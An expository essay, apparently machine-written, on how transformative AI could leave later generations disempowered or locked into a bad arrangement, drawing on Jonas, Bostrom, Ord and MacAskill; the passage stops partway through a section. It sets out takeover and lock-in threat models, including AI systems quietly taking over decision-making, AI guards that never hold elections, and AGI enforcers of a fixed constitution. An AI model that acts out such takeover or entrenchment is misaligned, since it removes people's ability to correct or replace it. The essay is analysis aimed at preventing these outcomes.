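# How transformative AI could leave later generations a degraded world, and whether the damage could be repaired

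## What later generations inherit and how it can be degraded

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the writing on its dangers is about whether people would survive it. Other work, with roots in environmental economics and moral philosophy, is about how much wealth and knowledge the survivors and their descendants would inherit, how much say they would have over what happens next, and whether they could repair the damage.

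Suppose that some generations from now nobody is poor, no one alive remembers a war, and medicine has cured most of what used to kill people. AI systems competently run the companies, draft the laws and decide which research gets money. People still vote, but no result changes what the systems do, and people cannot take the decisions back through courts, public office or protest. Any loss to the people born into this world would not show up in a count of deaths or ruined buildings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls this possibility permanent human disempowerment and puts it in a separate category from extinction and collapse. People stay numerous and prosperous but lose for good any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

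### What passes to the next generation

A generation passes on natural resources (soils, fisheries, ores, a stable climate), built wealth (houses, ports, power stations), knowledge and culture, working institutions, and the power to choose. Economists have long counted the physical items, but the others need some explanation.

The value of the knowledge and culture that later generations inherit depends on what survives as well as how much. Doubling the number of novels would not simply make up for losing half the world's languages. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes people's own cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity".

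Institutions are a separate item on the list because a society can keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to mobilise them, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. The power to choose is a generation's practical ability to set its own aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements it lives under. *What We Owe the Future*, an online essay of June 2026, makes this power the centre of the obligation to later generations. It advises against foreclosing options, so that grandchildren have as many choices as their grandparents had, and its examples include safe drinking water, coral reefs and free elections.

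### Whether more of one thing makes up for less of another

Environmental economists have argued for decades about a smaller version of this problem. They ask whether a generation that burns the oil but leaves behind universities and railways has treated its successors fairly. The economist Robert Solow's *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, in Resources, held that sustainability has to mean preserving productive capacity for the indefinite future. On this view, a society may use up a mineral if it leaves something equally useful in its place.

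That is weak sustainability. Neumayer, in *Weak versus Strong Sustainability*, places the whole dispute in one question, whether other forms of capital can substitute for natural capital. Proponents of weak sustainability think they can. Proponents of strong sustainability think they cannot. In symbols, let N be the stock of natural capital and B the stock of built capital, each with a price p that reflects how much one more unit adds to people's welfare. Weak sustainability asks only that the total

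p_N × N + p_B × B

should not fall from one generation to the next. Strong sustainability asks that N itself should not fall, or, in a common compromise, that it should stay above some critical level, with free substitution allowed beyond that. Take invented figures, with both prices set at 1. A generation receives 40 units of natural capital and 60 of built capital, and passes on 20 and 160. The total has risen from 100 to 180, so the weak test is satisfied. Natural capital has halved, so the strong test is not.

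Neumayer (2025), in *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, concludes that both camps rely on beliefs about future substitution and technical progress that nobody can falsify, and that neither can prove its test is right. He adds that good environmental outcomes depend on policy and do not follow more or less automatically from growth.

The same question applies to the rest of the inheritance. By the weak test, the rich world described above has left its children much better off, because wealth and knowledge have multiplied and these gains far outweigh any reasonable value placed on lost influence. Their inheritance is nonetheless degraded under a strong test applied to the power to choose. There is some reason to think the strong test suits the power to choose better than it suits a resource like copper. When copper runs short, somebody decides to use aluminium or to pay for research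 into something better, but a population with no say over how its wealth is used cannot use that wealth to gain one. People would also need influence to correct a mistake, including a mistake about what to value. Bostrom makes the related argument that if people today are deeply uncertain about what is ultimately worth having, preserving the ability to recognise it later and steer towards it is very valuable.

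The argument is not conclusive. Most people in history had little influence over their societies, and many would readily have accepted prosperity under competent administrators. Someone who thinks only welfare matters can say that the children in the example have been amply compensated. But that person must still assume that the administrators will stay competent and benevolent, since nobody could replace them if they did not.

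### Jonas and effects that nobody can undo

Living people can harm later generations, but Meyer (2008) notes in *Intergenerational Justice* that remote future people have no power over the living. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology makes this old imbalance the basis for a new kind of duty.

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argues that earlier moral systems took the short reach of human action for granted. Its effects fell on neighbours and contemporaries, and nature carried on undisturbed as cities rose and fell. Nobody needed a theory of duties to the distant future because nobody could do much to affect it. Technology now has effects that spread over the whole planet and last for long periods, and many of them are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation faces a new situation in which past experience gives little guidance. Meanwhile,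 people's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results. Jonas infers that people have a duty to find out what their actions will do and, where they cannot, a reason to hold back. His rule is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it to public policy more than to private conduct, since only collective action has effects on that scale.

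Because the rule includes the word "genuine", survival alone would not satisfy it. Jonas hints at what else he has in mind when he discusses drugs and brain stimulation as tools of social management. He argues that each time an impersonal mechanism bypasses the human way of dealing with human problems, it diminishes people's dignity, whatever the benefits. He was writing about medicated schoolchildren, but much the same complaint could be made about the rich world with its competent administrators.

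Jonas acknowledges that a person can sacrifice the future for the present without logical contradiction, so the duty to later generations needs some other foundation, and he says he gets stuck when he tries to supply one. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which *What We Owe the Future* sets out, adds a further difficulty. Today's policies affect who will be born, so the people living in a damaged future could not complain that a better policy would have left them better off, because under that policy they would never have existed. This is a problem for a duty not to harm particular individuals, but not for a duty about the conditions and possibilities that people pass on, whoever receives them. The essay also raises a political objection. Some 700 million people now lack clean water, secure food or basic medical care, and those who claim to act for the unborn answer to nobody, because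 the unborn cannot contradict them.

Another objection is practical: holding back may also be dangerous. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. It could burn just enough fuel to hover for a while, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn more and reach orbit. He concludes that people should look for a sustainable trajectory, which may include stages that could not be sustained for long. Jonas's premises are compatible with Bostrom's analogy, but the two support different advice about restraint, and nobody knows how long humanity could safely hold back.

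Jonas took his examples from ecology and biomedicine. His question now applies to AI because AI can take over decision-making itself. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, describe systems that plan, use tools and carry out long sequences of actions, and organisations that delegate to them because they seem more capable or cheaper than people. Each handover may be sensible, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people object and change course. *What We Owe the Future* adds that governments have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and spending, and that AI could remove that need. It quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who says democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". These arguments describe mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities, and they warn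 that many of the scenarios depend on capabilities not yet demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise.

### Existential catastrophe

Many losses are temporary. Philosophers call a loss an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and large enough to spoil the whole future. Bostrom sorts these catastrophes into four classes, three of which leave people, or some other intelligent life from Earth, in existence. He defines the classes in terms of technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

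Human extinction, in this scheme, means extinction before technological maturity. For example, a group could use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, after which the computers would also stop because nobody would be left to run the power stations. It is less clear whether humanity would count as extinct if AI systems killed everyone and carried on by themselves. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and machines that went on developing science and technology might qualify. Sienicki and Sienicki use the biological definition, under which extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive. They stress that extinction is hard to establish, because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so wrecking global institutions would not by itself kill everyone.

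In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, level off, or repeatedly collapse and recover. It would level off, for example, under a world government that used AI surveillance to detect every opponent and banned further research. Bostrom argues that a permanent collapse needs an explanation of why nobody rebuilds, such as the destruction of a critical resource. He is sceptical of endless cycles because their cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilisation every time but never strong enough to kill everybody, which becomes less likely as the number of cycles grows.

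A flawed realisation is a future that reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value is achieved, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. In Bostrom's main example, AI systems replace biological minds and build a wealthy, capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so arguably nobody is there to enjoy it. Another version begins well and then decays, for instance through wasteful competition in a large population of machine intelligences.

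In subsequent ruination, people reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. For example, a flourishing civilisation might entrust its defence to AI systems and, centuries later, make a change to them that turns them against it. Bostrom thinks the probability may be low, because a mature civilisation would have settlements beyond Earth, few dangerous technologies left to discover and very good advice. He also thinks people today can do little about it beyond getting the earlier stages right.

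If its technology matures, the rich world whose people have no influence might count as a flawed realisation, but that is a matter of judgement. The criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive. Placing a future in either of the other two classes requires deciding how much value it contains, and people who agree on every fact about this example could still disagree about that.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more simply, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By this he means getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation continues in a terrible form. He uses "humanity" loosely. In *The Precipice* (2020), an interview about the book, he told the Future of Life Institute that he includes "our rightful heirs",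 who might be digital beings. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that the definition leaves room for the value of other animals and the environment. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord also counts destruction that is not total, such as a permanent collapse that leaves some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery.

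Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes definitions based on lost value from those based on lost potential. A civilisation that could still do wonderful things but never does them loses the value while, in one sense, keeping its potential. For most purposes, it is enough to define an existential catastrophe, roughly as Ord does, as an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies.

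### Recovery, restoration and irreversible loss

The word "permanently" in that definition needs care because people can get back what they have lost through recovery or restoration. Recovery means regaining lost capacities, such as industry, institutions or control, though not necessarily in the old form. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise consider a civilisation recovered if it again has enough capacity for a viable future, even if its states and technologies look nothing like today's. Restoration means deliberately bringing back a particular thing, such as a species, a language or an institution.

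The difference between recovery and restoration matters because ordinary wants drive much of recovery. People who are cold and hungry will try to grow food and generate heat without anyone telling them to rebuild civilisation. Reviving a dead language, by contrast, takes someone who wants that particular language back and has enough recordings or texts to work from. A society could therefore recover completely while restoring almost nothing it had lost. In the rich world without influence, people would need to recover control, but they are comfortable, so they lack the pressure that normally drives recovery.

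A change is irreversible if no one will ever have both the means and the will to undo it. Extinction is the clearest case, since people can prevent it but no one would be left to reverse it. Irreversibility is harder to establish in other cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves "strict" loss of control over AI for harms that nobody can contain, notably extinction, and calls less absolute forms "bounded". The International AI Safety Report, which the playbook discusses, uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which could cover situations where people have not yet found a path as well as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who claims a loss is permanent must explain what blocks every realistic route to recovery.

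Sometimes people are able to reverse a change but don't want to. The rulers of a surveillance state could dismantle it, but they want to keep their power. Or suppose people in the rich world had kept a working legal right to take decisions back from the AI systems, and never used it. Calling that arrangement irreversible is a prediction about what people not yet born will want, which evidence about hardware or law can't settle. It also matters why they never use the right. If each generation understands the alternative and decides against it, then each has inherited the power to choose and is using it. But if the systems also run the schools and the news, and nobody can imagine living differently any more, then later generations have inherited the legal right with very little of the choice it was meant to protect.

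## How the size of the loss is measured

The number of deaths gives a rough idea of the size of a war or an epidemic. When people survive but inherit less than they might have had, the loss is the gap between what happens and what would otherwise have happened, added up for as long as the gap lasts. Its size therefore depends on what one chooses to measure, how long the future is, and whether the gap ever closes.

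### Four kinds of future

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) picture each possible future as a line on a graph, with time along the bottom. Civilisation's long-term trajectory is its path over the whole period in which it could exist. They include any civilisation that traces back to the people alive today, even one led by machines, because people's descendants will probably become a different species over such periods anyway.

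They sort trajectories into four types. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly recognisable. United Nations population projections for 2100 ranged from about 9.5 to 13.5 billion, and either figure would fit this type. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do civilisation significant harm. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the reachable parts of the cosmos. A single future can belong to several types, since a breakthrough in AI might lead to a catastrophe or to settlements around other stars.

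Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially given what astronomy predicts. This affects the baseline against which a loss is measured. If industry collapsed for good in 2050, later generations would lose both today's standard of living and whatever civilisation would have become.

The vertical axis of the graph has no label because people with different values would track different things. The size of the population matters to someone who cares about total wellbeing but not to someone who cares about average wellbeing, and someone who cares most about the worst off needs to know about inequality. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and if enough of them suffered badly enough, counting animals may put the total value of the present world below zero. In the rich world whose people have no influence, a graph of income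 climbs steadily, while a graph of people's say over their own society falls to its lowest level and stays there.

The shape of the long-term trajectory also affects what people should do now. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare over all time, Baum and colleagues list five possible priorities: preventing extinction, preventing a permanent loss of advanced civilisation, speeding up good technology, speeding up space settlement, and improving welfare in the near term. Each would be right under some factual assumptions. Improving near-term welfare would be right, for example, if nothing anyone does today changes the trajectory. Baum and colleagues complain that earlier writers mostly argued for the first two without careful empirical study of the trajectories.

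### The chance of surviving times the value of surviving

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, reduces the whole graph to two numbers. S is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. F is the expected value of the future if that happens, as a share of the best feasible future, by which he means one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A near-total loss is anything within 0.001 of zero. Since futures without survival add almost nothing to the sum,

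expected value ≈ S × F.

If S = 0.8 and F = 0.10, which are close to MacAskill's own views, the expected value is 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise S to 1 and the expected value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising F from 0.10 to 0.125 would produce the same gain, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10. Raising F to 1 would produce a gain of 0.72, 36 times as much.

The ratio of 36 is very sensitive to its inputs. With S = 0.65 and F = 0.5 it falls to 1.9, and with S = 0.99 and F = 0.01 it rises to 9,801. All these inputs are judgements, and nobody has measured F. The ratio also compares solving each problem completely, but one may be much harder to make progress on than the other. MacAskill thinks that if the case for working on F fails, this difference in difficulty is probably the reason.

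Whether a loss counts against S or F depends on how much value is left, regardless of who is in charge or how many people have died. An AI takeover that left the world practically worthless would count against S, while one that left a twentieth of the possible value would count against F. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, who set out the model in detail, admit that this can be unintuitive. By the same rule, the rich world without influence probably counts as a low F.

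S and F are also connected. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. If someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, that is strong evidence that the world is badly run. The probability that it is badly run rises from 50% to 95%, and the expected F drops from 10% to 1.9%. Averting the catastrophe was therefore worth only about a fifth of what it would have been worth with an F of 10%. Something similar may apply to recovery, because a society that has rebuilt after a collapse was prone to collapse in the first place, although it may have learned from the experience.

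Even the baseline of zero is uncertain. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other life on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. This is a guess about hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but if they are right, a pandemic that killed all humans and spared other species would not destroy all the value of the future.

### How bad, how long, and whether it would have happened anyway

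An estimate for the whole future does not show how much difference one decision makes. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) calculates the total value of a state of affairs by multiplying its significance (its average value per unit of time) by its persistence (how long it lasts). The paper's third factor is contingency, which is how far that value depends on a particular choice or event. One way to express contingency is as the share of the state's duration in which it would not have existed without that choice or event.

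Suppose a government gives AI systems sole control over which research gets public money, and as a result society loses a tenth of a normal century's value in each of the next 20 centuries. The significance is −0.1 per century, the persistence is 20 centuries, and the total is −2. Suppose also that, without this decision, another government would have done the same thing two centuries later, and the arrangement would have ended on the same date. Then 18 of the 20 bad centuries would have happened anyway, so the contingency is 2/20, or 0.1, and the original decision accounts for a loss of 0.2.

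When a loss looks permanent, it is easy to overlook its contingency, which is how much the loss depends on a particular decision. If competition would eventually push every society into the same arrangement, whoever introduces it first has only brought the loss forward. Blocking that decision would then achieve little unless it also changed what happened next.

### Losses that heal and losses that do not

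Recovery affects persistence, and a simple model shows by how much. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let a century of undamaged civilisation be worth 1. A disaster destroys a share d of that value, and in each later century people repair a fraction h of whatever damage remains. The total cost is

d + d(1 − h) + d(1 − h)² + … = d/h.

If nobody ever repairs the damage, the cost is d × T, where T is the number of centuries civilisation lasts.

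Let d = 0.3, h = 0.05 and T = 10,000. At this rate of recovery, repairing half the damage takes more than thirteen centuries. Even so, the total loss is only 6 if the damage heals, compared with 3,000 if it is permanent. If there is a 1% chance that the damage is permanent, that chance contributes 0.01 × 3,000 = 30 to the expected loss, and the 99% chance of recovery contributes about 6. Permanent damage therefore accounts for five-sixths of the expected loss, and it would account for more than half at any probability above about 0.2%.

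Different assumptions can reverse this result:

| Assumption | Cost if the damage heals | Cost if it is permanent | Added by a 1% chance of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centuries, no discounting | 6 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Only 100 centuries | 6 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 centuries, but a 1% risk per century that something else ends civilisation | 5 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 centuries, but each year counts for 1% less than the year before | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.005 |

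The permanence of the damage dominates the size of the loss only if the future is long. A steady 1% risk per century that some unrelated disaster ends civilisation has much the same effect as cutting the horizon to 100 centuries, because civilisation would then last about 100 centuries on average. Someone who thinks humanity faces high risks indefinitely should therefore worry less about permanent damage. For permanence to still dominate, that person would have to expect the risks to fall a long way at some point.

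Discounting matters even more, because if each year counts for 1% less than the year before, it makes almost no difference whether the damage ever heals. Baum and colleagues note that some ethical theories value effects equally whenever they occur, while others discount later ones. There are good reasons to discount money, since later people may be richer and a pound may help them less. It is harder to defend the claim that a person's suffering matters less because it happens in 2500.

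The model also assumes that an undamaged century is always worth 1. The total loss from a permanent 30% reduction would be more than 3,000 if civilisation would otherwise have kept growing, and less if most of the value was going to come in the next few centuries. The last step multiplies a small probability by a large loss and treats the result as a guide to action. Thorstad (2021) argues in *The scope of longtermism* that the best choice for the long-term future may be the best choice overall in fewer situations than longtermists tend to suppose. The illustration is relevant only to decisions that noticeably change the chance that the damage is permanent, and for most decisions nobody knows whether they do.

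### Where a probability of permanence would come from

The 1% in the illustration stood for the chance that a disaster, once it had happened, would never heal. Sienicki and Sienicki keep this probability separate from the chance of the disaster itself. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let E be any of three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse, or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three once C has occurred. Then

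P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers the possibility that people could permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, Q is 90%, and the chance of permanent disempowerment by a gradual route is 2%. The total is 1% + 2% = 3%. Halving either the chance of catastrophe or the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent would reduce the total to 2.5%. Neither change would affect the gradual route, which is the larger risk in this example.

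Q is difficult to use by itself. Suppose the 10% consists of an 8% chance of a mild catastrophe, from which people always recover, and a 2% chance of a severe one, from which they recover half the time. Q is then 90%, and the risk of a permanent outcome through catastrophe is 1%. If a new safeguard prevents all the mild catastrophes and half the severe ones, Q falls to 50%, even though the risk of a permanent outcome halves to 0.5%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and conclude that one should judge a safeguard by the total risk.

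They also warn against estimating a separate Q for each of the three outcomes and multiplying the results, because one failure could cause several outcomes at once. For example, people might rebuild their industry after a catastrophe and find that AI systems still control it. A high Q is compatible with a slow and painful recovery, even one that involves a thousand years of poverty, as long as the poverty eventually ends.

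Sienicki and Sienicki describe the equation as accounting and estimate no probabilities. They say that anyone who uses it still has to explain how a catastrophe would lead to a permanent outcome.

### Whether most surviving futures fall far short

MacAskill's figure of 0.10 for F needs some defence. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future without poverty, war or disease could easily be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one, although it sounds much better than that. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. A future falls short of this standard if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They accept that it is not intuitively obvious that most good futures fall short.

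Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are very happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, at peace, and living alongside restored nature. They then look for serious flaws that the inhabitants might never notice. Any arrangement risks being seriously flawed on some reasonable moral view. The law might treat digital minds as property, even though they vastly outnumber people and could have had much better lives. If it gave them the vote instead, they would soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster on the view that human values are specially important. People might fill the world with pleasant experiences when what matters is friendship and understanding, or the other way round. Whoever reached other star systems first might keep them.

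History gives this argument some support. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and the wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims.

A toy model shows how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent world. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, some fifteen times the average. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent, and a wise and well-governed society might well get many things right together. If each society scored the same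 on all five factors, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times higher.

The essay also sets aside deliberate efforts to reach the best outcome, whatever it may be. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. A narrow target therefore makes a low F likely only if people don't aim at it or can't agree on what it is.

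Another reply is that the argument depends on value continuing to rise with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this absurd may prefer a bounded view, on which value levels off as resources grow. If it levels off early enough, a hundred billion happy people might already achieve most of the possible value.

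MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that very few bounded views have this result. On some bounded views, the limit applies to the universe as a whole. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that people can change its total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a slight change, so these views are linear in practice. On other views, the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, with separate limits for good and bad things. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would come close to the limit on good things. But if it used even one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad, that would be a whole star system of it, enough to pull the future below halfway.

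The remaining possibility is to subtract the bad from the good and apply a single limit to the result. This view makes a mostly great future easy to reach. But it also means that if the good and bad things across millions of galaxies almost cancelled out, adding one happy solar system could turn a future as bad as extinction into a near-perfect one. And if there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future could make extinction preferable.

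These objections are serious, but a reader could reasonably find them easier to accept than the gamble that a linear view recommends. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mostly leave out moral views on which some pairs of futures cannot be compared, though they don't claim that such views are unreasonable. Averaging across theories does not settle the question. In one of their examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on a linear view, for an average of about 0.53. This assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse find other methods more plausible, and those give the linear view more weight.

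This disagreement affects how much a recovery is worth. On a linear view, a civilisation that rebuilds after a collapse but never leaves Earth does hardly better than one that never rebuilds, so the value of rebuilding depends on whether it restores the chance to go further. If value levels off early, a decent rebuilt world on Earth regains most of the value at stake.

### Whether anyone is worse off

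All these methods compare the total value of two futures, whether or not the same people live in both. Usually the people are different, which raises Parfit's non-identity problem. If a government hands its economic planning to AI systems this year, the change affects who meets whom and when couples conceive, and after a century or two hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. These people may have almost no say over their society, but if their lives are well worth living, the policy does not seem to have harmed them, because harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

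Parfit's own response was that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. If the same number of people would live either way, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse, whoever they are. This is probably the most natural reply, and MacAskill's model relies on something like it. The comparison is harder when a policy also changes how many people will live, as AI policy might. Adding up everyone's wellbeing then seems to imply that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and never found a theory that avoided it to his satisfaction.

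Other philosophers keep the idea that wrongs must have victims but change the definition of harm. On one version, people harm their successors by leaving them below some decent minimum, whatever the alternative would have been. Survivors who go hungry in a ruined world are harmed in this sense, but people in a rich world without influence are harmed only if the minimum includes some control over one's society as well as income and health. A similar reply is that people may have a right to govern themselves, which earlier generations can violate even if the victims are glad to be alive. Critics respond that someone who owes her existence to the violation, and is happy to exist, might waive the right.

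One can also accept Parfit's reasoning and deny that the policy wrongs anyone in the distant future. But Baum and colleagues note that even theories which value only existing people can give the long term some weight, because existing people care about what happens after them.

The problem has less force if AI changes society quickly, because it does not arise for anyone who would exist whichever policy was chosen, including everybody already alive. If people lost control of their governments within the next thirty years, today's children would spend most of their lives under the new arrangement. They could make the ordinary complaint that somebody had made them worse off.

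### What a full recovery cannot return

In the healing model, a civilisation that recovers completely still suffers a loss of d/h. Recovery stops the loss from growing but does not undo it. Prosperity three centuries later does not bring back people who died in a collapse or compensate those who spent their lives hungry. For anyone who counts harms to particular people, these may be the greatest losses, but a calculation over 10,000 centuries can make them look negligible.

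Delay also reduces how much of the universe can ever be reached from Earth. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, and each year a few of them move beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth, even at the speed of light. Ord estimates that the reachable part of the universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, that is about four a year. A recovery that took 10,000 years would put about 40,000 galaxies, or two-millionths of the total, permanently out of reach.

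Bostrom counted lives instead in a 2003 essay on what he called astronomical waste. He was mainly concerned with wasted energy, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10¹⁴ potential human lives, or about 10²⁹ if minds could run on computers. His estimates depend on speculative assumptions about future technology, and he counts people who would never exist as a loss.

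Bostrom's enormous figures are compatible with Ord's tiny one, because a tiny fraction of an enormous future is still a very large number of lives. Bostrom concluded that delay matters much less than safety. He argued that, for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate, a delay of 10 million years would put about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

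## How advanced AI could make an arrangement permanent

Every government in history has either fallen or changed a great deal, including many whose rulers expected them to last for ever. Rulers died, their heirs had other ideas, soldiers rebelled, foreign armies invaded, and new technology changed who could hold power. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes of change and perhaps remove some, so a bad arrangement in a society run by AI might never give way to something else.

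### What has ended regimes so far

A ruler who has silenced every opponent still grows old and has to hand power to somebody else. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Democracies change more gradually, as younger voters replace older ones. But death may matter less than Caplan's examples suggest. The paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, evidently because most dictators lose power in some other way first.

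Many totalitarian governments face a rebellion. In *Will tech help totalitarians?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that a government falls when enough of the people who could fight coordinate against it. Totalitarian governments therefore try to stop opponents from discovering how many others share their views. They control schools and the news, and plant spies, including among their own officials. But the spies, soldiers and censors are people, and a regime that depends on them can fall if they change sides or stand aside.

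Outsiders also end regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreign countries can also unsettle a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost eliminated guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

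New technology has changed values as well as armies. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds more mundane causes of change: governments have never been able to monitor everything, droughts and shortages upset their plans, and most elected governments would rather improve society than keep it unchanged.

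### What counts as lock-in

Writers on this subject use "lock-in" for the moment when change of this kind stops, but they disagree about its exact meaning. Toby Ord says that lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that whether a change is possible depends on who is supposed to make it. For example, AI guards designed with a deep aversion to holding elections would have the physical power to hold one but would never do so. It is unclear whether an election is possible in that case.

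Under one proposed definition, a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and far less afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another would be a wave of independent space expeditions, after which no authority could ever coordinate all the settlers again. The definition's proponents are most concerned with global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others. To count, such lock-in must last for millions of years, though not necessarily for ever, and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

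In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, though he finds the term awkward. It suggests that no one can change the arrangement, but in one of the central cases a ruler could change it at any time and chooses not to. It also suggests that nothing changes, but a society could be locked into an endless cycle of booms and crashes. Or the long-term future might depend on whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligent AI arrives, even if either system would later change beyond recognition. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "path dependence", which means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. He sees lock-in as a large and predictable amount of path dependence, with no sharp threshold.

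Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the definition treats a dictator's rash decree the same way as the settled opinion of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a good argument. The next generation keeps the power to choose only in the second case.

### An institution that AGI could keep running

The most detailed argument that permanence is possible concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. MacAskill imagines a country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI authority over the police and the army, which also consist of AI systems and robots, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it periodically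 reloads the original to check that they are still faithful. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

Finnveden and colleagues defend each part of this scheme, beginning with the record of what the founders wanted. Writing preserves only a little of what people think, so nobody can now find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about embryo research. An AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and its designers could store the AGI's whole mind. If it becomes possible to run a detailed computer model of a human brain, they could store the founders themselves.

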